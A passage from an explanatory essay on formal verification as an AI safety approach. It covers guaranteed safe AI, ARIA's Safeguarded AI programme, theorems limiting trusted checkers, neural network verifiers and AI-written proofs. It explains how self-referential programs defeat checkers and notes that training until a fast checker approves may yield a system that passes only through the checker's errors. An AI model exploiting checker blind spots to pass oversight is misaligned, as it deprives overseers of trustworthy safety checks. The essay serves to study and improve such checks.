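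They also overstate the effect of halting when they write that it makes a system's other properties decidable. The claim holds for inputs of fixed size, as in their neural network example, but not for Rice's primitive recursive programs. They add that a decidable question may be intractable, and that a system whose alignment is decidable may be misaligned.

One objection is that each certificate covers only one fixed system. Amer and colleagues note that a correctness proof for an operating-system kernel is not a method for judging unrelated programs. A new component or an extra loop also calls for a new proof, which is a real burden for developers who change their systems every few weeks. This doesn't count against the certificates themselves, since a passenger needs to know that their own aircraft is safe and doesn't need a procedure for judging every possible aircraft.

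### World model, specification, verifier

Melo and colleagues present their argument as support for Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, who argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro want software and hardware, including DNA synthesis machines and drones, that provably obey stated rules. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro answers the halting problem much as CSER does, saying that "we don't need to verify general software" because engineers can design systems with verification in mind. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which an automated tool extracted the algorithm an AI had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it in Python. His team then proved that the resulting program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

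Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned these ideas into a general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
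- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Without a world model, one can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, for example that it never prints a certain string. A world model is meant to extend the proof to what happens after an output is delivered, which is when a text does harm. The guarantee may be a proof covering all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

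Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't guarantee that a program is safe, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present state of AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

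### Defining harm and modelling the world

One sample specification from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI never takes an action that may plausibly harm a human. This requires formal definitions of harm and causation. They cite proposals for both but concede that neither is easy to formalise in general, and no definition of harm is generally accepted. They suggest defining harm separately for each context, or using several specifications at once.

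Narrow definitions work well for some purposes. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives the example of a program that provably never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The same commenter asks how anyone could specify that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that sets off an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. That specification would have to cover every way the rest of the world can break.

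Andrew Dickson's own criticism is mainly about world models. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world is not one. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the code was free of certain internal faults, not anything about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating whole human bodies for years.

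Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model only has to be a sound overapproximation, not exact. A sound overapproximation allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. If the system is safe in every case the model allows, it is safe in the real one. Such a model also doesn't need complete data on initial conditions. In case the model is wrong, Ammann would add a runtime monitor that compares observations with predictions and switches to a more cautious backup controller when they diverge.

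This is a good answer for temperatures but a much less convincing one for people. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction would be sound, but almost no message would be provably safe under it.

The two sides also address different claims about DNA. Dickson considers whether a proof could show that an arbitrary sequence is harmless, while a reader of the essay objects that the actual proposal covers narrower claims, such as that a machine can't synthesise certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known pathogens is feasible for the same reason that monitoring for listed actions is, but it likewise misses anything not on the list, such as a new pathogen.

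### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas has moved towards the easier cases. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, was the programme's original director. The first plan, from 2024, was to show that powerful AI could work in safety-critical fields if a "gatekeeper" verified its outputs. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning for this. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

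The money went instead to open-source tools with which AI agents can write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, gave a second reason in May 2026 for the change. Ammann wrote in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes. The programme ends in late 2027.

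Formal verification has a good record in security. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann notes that the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the system, and hopes that AI will change this.

The new plan avoids much of Dickson's criticism, since a specification for a firewall doesn't have to define harm or model a human body. It is also less ambitious, because the programme will mostly verify software that AI systems write, and correct software doesn't make the AI that wrote it safe. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified tools but says this is no substitute for working on AI safety.

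### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A more recent theorem concerns the verifier itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
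- A system is human-level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can solve it too, with a probability above zero.

Let A be a system that reads programs and tries to identify the "well-behaved" ones, which halt on every input. In the simplest version of the proof, A is deterministic and always finishes. Now consider this program:

```
GodelProgram():
    if A(GodelProgram) = "well-behaved":
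        loop for ever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever and A's answer is false. An accurate A therefore never outputs this, so the program returns 0 and is well-behaved. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program halts, but A can't give that answer. By the same construction, if A always finishes and never does anything harmful itself, there is a harmless program that A can't certify as harmless.

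The problem remains on finite computers. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that, if A is accurate, the program doesn't halt within T steps. A itself can't reach that answer without running for almost T steps.

Panigrahy and Sharan, whose paper appeared at the FORC conference in 2026, define "human-level" so strictly that a system fails if it misses one problem. They accept that such a system may still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The people in the proof have an extra premise, that A is accurate, but they don't reason better than A. If that premise is wrong, their conclusion may be wrong too. Engineers could build the premise into a new system, but that system would have its own GodelProgram.

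The limits on checkers look like a small problem for proof-carrying code and guaranteed safe AI. A sound checker that people trust will fail to approve some programs that those people can see are safe, but the programs used to prove this run the checker on their own text, which few ordinary programs do. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such self-reference may be less far-fetched in general-purpose AI. A self-modifying AI that runs its own checker before deciding what to do next would come close to this kind of self-reference.

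## How hard it is to check real AI systems

Whether a deployed AI counts as an arbitrary program depends on how much of the surrounding software one includes. A language model is a neural network that reads a text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). One pass through the network always ends. To produce an answer, ordinary software runs the network repeatedly, appending one new token to the text each time. An agent adds tools to this loop, such as a file system or a computer for running code.

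### From one pass to an agent

Language models read only a limited amount of text at a time. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model with such a limit is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no other memory. Whether it halts is therefore decidable, but the number of states is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different texts of 1,000 tokens.

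An external memory removes the limit. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to a memory it could read and write. With a fixed set of prompts and no further training, the system exactly simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

Whether a language model can do this without external memory depends on the assumptions. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network that weighs every earlier token when it computes the next one. Many proofs that transformers are universal use a different transformer for each input length, or numbers whose precision grows with the length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision can't even do arithmetic on expressions of every length, however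 many intermediate steps it writes out, because its encoding of token positions eventually repeats and very small weights round to zero. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) credits Li and Wang with a proof of universality at constant precision, which rests on different assumptions.

The result for agents is more robust. Qiao and colleagues prove that finite-precision transformers can carry out any Turing machine's computation if they run in a loop with a memory and simple tools. Coding agents have all of these, and they can also write a program and run it on an ordinary computer.

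Assumption 2 of Alfonseca and colleagues requires an agent to run every program it receives, but an agent that can run any program doesn't have to run them all. Still, CSER's reply that engineers choose which programs to build only partly fits agents. Engineers choose the loop, the tools and the limits on time and memory. But training sets the network's parameters, and the agent writes its code after deployment, so nobody has designed either line by line. Engineers can make every question about a run decidable by limiting its length, but finding the answers still takes computation.

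### What a time limit buys

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out that price. Suppose programs may run for at most T steps and one action is forbidden. Anyone can find out whether a program performs the action by running it in isolation for T steps. A checker that reads the code might hope to answer sooner. Let D be such a checker, and consider this program:

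```
Contrary(T):
    run D on Contrary's own text, with time limit T
    if D outputs "safe":
        perform the forbidden action
    else:
        stop
```

If D answers well before Contrary's time limit, its answer is wrong whichever one it gives. A checker that is always right must therefore run until Contrary reaches that limit, which takes about T steps. The exact number depends on how efficiently one program can run another, but on standard models of a computer the difference is only a constant factor. Contrary's text grows only with the number of digits in T, so a very short program can force the checker to do a huge amount of work.

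The same argument applies to finite memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations, so if it hasn't performed the forbidden action after 2^m steps, it never will. For 1,000 bits, that is about 10^301 steps, and a laptop has more than 10^11 bits. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always correctly decides whether a program performs the action within this limit needs on the order of 2^m steps for some program whose length is only proportional to m. The checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

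The theorem covers only checkers that are right about every program. A sound checker can reject Contrary at once. Pérez-Acle also built safe programs that four simple sound checkers could never approve. Each program was less than 1,000 characters longer than the checker it was written against.

### Proving things about a neural network

A neural network processes a single input quickly, but checking it is hard because there are so many possible inputs. A typical robustness property requires the network to classify every image within a small distance of a given image in the same way. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about 10^1465 variants, far too many to test.

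Verifiers reason about all the variants together. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with one input x, three ReLU units and one output y:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
h3 = max(0, x + 2)
y  = h1 + h2 + h3
```

Suppose the network assigns an input to class A if y is below 4.5 and to class B otherwise. At x = 0, y is 2, so the class is A. Showing that the network is robust within a distance of 1 means proving that every x from −1 to 1 is also in class A.

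Each unit is either on, passing its sum through, or off. Once one fixes which units are on, y is a linear function of x and its maximum is easy to find. Three units give 2^3 = 8 cases. The third unit is always on, because x + 2 is at least 1, which leaves four:

- If h1 is on and h2 is off, x is at least 0 and y = 2x + 2, which is at most 4.
- If h1 is off and h2 is on, x is at most 0 and y = 2.
- If both are on or both are off, x is 0 and y = 2.

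The output never exceeds 4, so the network is robust. With n units there are up to 2^n cases.

Bound propagation avoids most of them. Its simplest form computes a range for each unit. Here h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1 and h3 lies between 1 and 3, so y is at most 5. That doesn't prove y is below 4.5, because the calculation ignores that h1 and h2 can't both be 1 for the same x. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem on one unit and recomputes the ranges. If x is at least 0, h2 is 0 and y is at most 4. If x is at most 0, h1 is 0, h3 is at most 2 and y is at most 3. Checking these two cases, instead of eight, proves that y is below 4.5.

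Sloping bounds avoid even that split. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. These lines add up to 1, so y is at most 1 + (x + 2), which is at most 4. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such bounds as a sound overapproximation, which is also what Ammann asks of a world model. If the bounds allow an output that violates the property, we still don't know whether the property holds.

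Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied case-splitting in *Reluplex* to networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which give up to 2 × 10^90 cases. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that earlier methods could end up trying every combination, whereas Reluplex delays splitting on a unit as long as possible. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adds that the algorithm often never has to split on a given unit. Even so, some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days and some never finished.

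Katz and colleagues also argued that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but an algorithm that always found one quickly would quickly solve thousands of other problems that most researchers believe are intractable. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer.

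This hardness is proved by a reduction, as undecidability is. One can translate a logical formula into a ReLU network with one input for each variable. One part of the network evaluates the formula, and another tests whether every input is exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input that passes the test and makes the formula true therefore solves the formula.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines sloping bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. A deliberately basic entry, which searches for counterexamples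 and then tries bounds without splitting, settled 46%.

These percentages are weak evidence about large models. Almost a third of the problems concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model converts each sentence into numbers, and the verifier checks only what the small classifier does with those numbers. The two vision transformers in the competition have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification easier, and the models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

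The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters but is used in only 18 problems, some of which allow just one pixel to change. Flan-U-PaLM has about 3,900 times as many parameters as VGG16 and seven million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Openly available language models have since passed a trillion parameters. The gap is very large, although parameter counts are only a rough measure of difficulty, which also depends on how many inputs may vary and by how much.

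Verifiers also make mistakes. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers are based on exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), existing network verifiers can't rule out faults in the software that runs a network.

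Questions about texts of any length are harder still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies fixed-precision transformers that accept or reject a text. Whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is decidable, but the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case every algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This lower bound is proved, whereas the intractability of NP-complete problems is widely believed but unproved.

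*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but leave some questions unanswered. Other verifiers certify only parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for the small language models BERT-tiny and GPT-2. It can certify, for instance, which token gets the most weight from one attention head, a component that determines how much each token influences another. The certificate covers a limited set of variations on the input and doesn't establish that the model's answer is safe.

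### Random programs and hostile ones

Worst-case results don't show how often hard cases arise. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a simple machine. About 1.6% performed the forbidden action, usually within the first few steps. Among the longest programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and running it for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Running each program for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length.

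Longer tests don't remove every kind of error. Pérez-Acle also tested a confidentiality rule, which requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. The wrongly rejected programs publish the same endless sequence at different speeds depending on the secret, so at any moment one run is ahead of the other.

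Programs written against a checker gave very different results. Pérez-Acle wrote a version of Contrary for each of eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was always right. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction.

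The random programs are weak evidence about AI. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose behaviour the analysis couldn't determine, and these may include the hardest cases. A random string of 24 instructions also rarely does anything complicated, whereas training searches for parameters that produce complicated, useful behaviour. Developers fix the failures they find in testing, so the remaining failures tend to be ones the tests miss, and attackers look for those. Pérez-Acle says the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave.

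Something similar to Contrary can arise unintentionally. If developers keep training a system until a fast checker approves it, they may get a safe system or one that passes only because of the checker's errors.

Engineers can make networks harder or easier to verify. The tool ReluSplitter, which supplied problems for VNN-COMP, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but a verifier can no longer use bounds to determine whether certain units are on or off. Certified training instead optimises a network to be easy to prove robust. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness checks. The verifier failed to finish 2,994 of them, about 5%.

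One network trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and 6.6% of its checks ran out of time. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but 14.3% of its checks ran out of time. This resembles the trade-off between capability and control that Yampolskiy conjectured, but it isn't a general law, since the wider network was no harder to check when both were trained for changes of up to 8/255. Those two networks classified only about 57% of images correctly, and the verifier proved them correct and robust on about 35%. Engineers can choose networks that are easier to verify, as CSER's argument suggests, but so far they lose a lot of accuracy by doing so.

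### AI-written proofs

AI is making some kinds of proof easier to produce, because it can now write software together with a proof that the software meets its specification. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications in three programming languages designed for such proofs. The models succeeded on 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On a related task in Dafny alone, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Current models probably do better than these 2025 ones.

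AI can write network verifiers too. A team at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, settling 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded wrong answers. This strong result doesn't prove that Vibecheck is sound.

Making proofs easier to produce helps more with ordinary code than with trained networks. A programmer, human or AI, can write code with the proof in mind and rewrite any part that is hard to verify. Training produces parameters that work but no explanation of why they work, and a short proof may not exist. A counterexample to robustness is always short, since it is just an input, but a proof that none exists may have to cover exponentially many cases. If every robust network had a short proof of its robustness, NP and coNP, two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different,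 would be the same. A better theorem prover can find a short proof faster only if one exists.

*BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of a transformer with simplified versions and uses a theorem, checked in Lean, to bound the total error from the errors of the individual blocks. The theorem needs a limit on how much each block can magnify a difference in its input. *BlockCert* could not prove a suitable limit over all inputs for real models, so it assumed one and measured the errors on sample texts. It doesn't claim a guarantee for every input to a real language model.

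Omohundro recommends an arrangement that avoids this problem for an agent that writes code. A trusted system checks a proof for each program before it runs, so the operator needs no proof about the network, but what the agent tells people remains unchecked.
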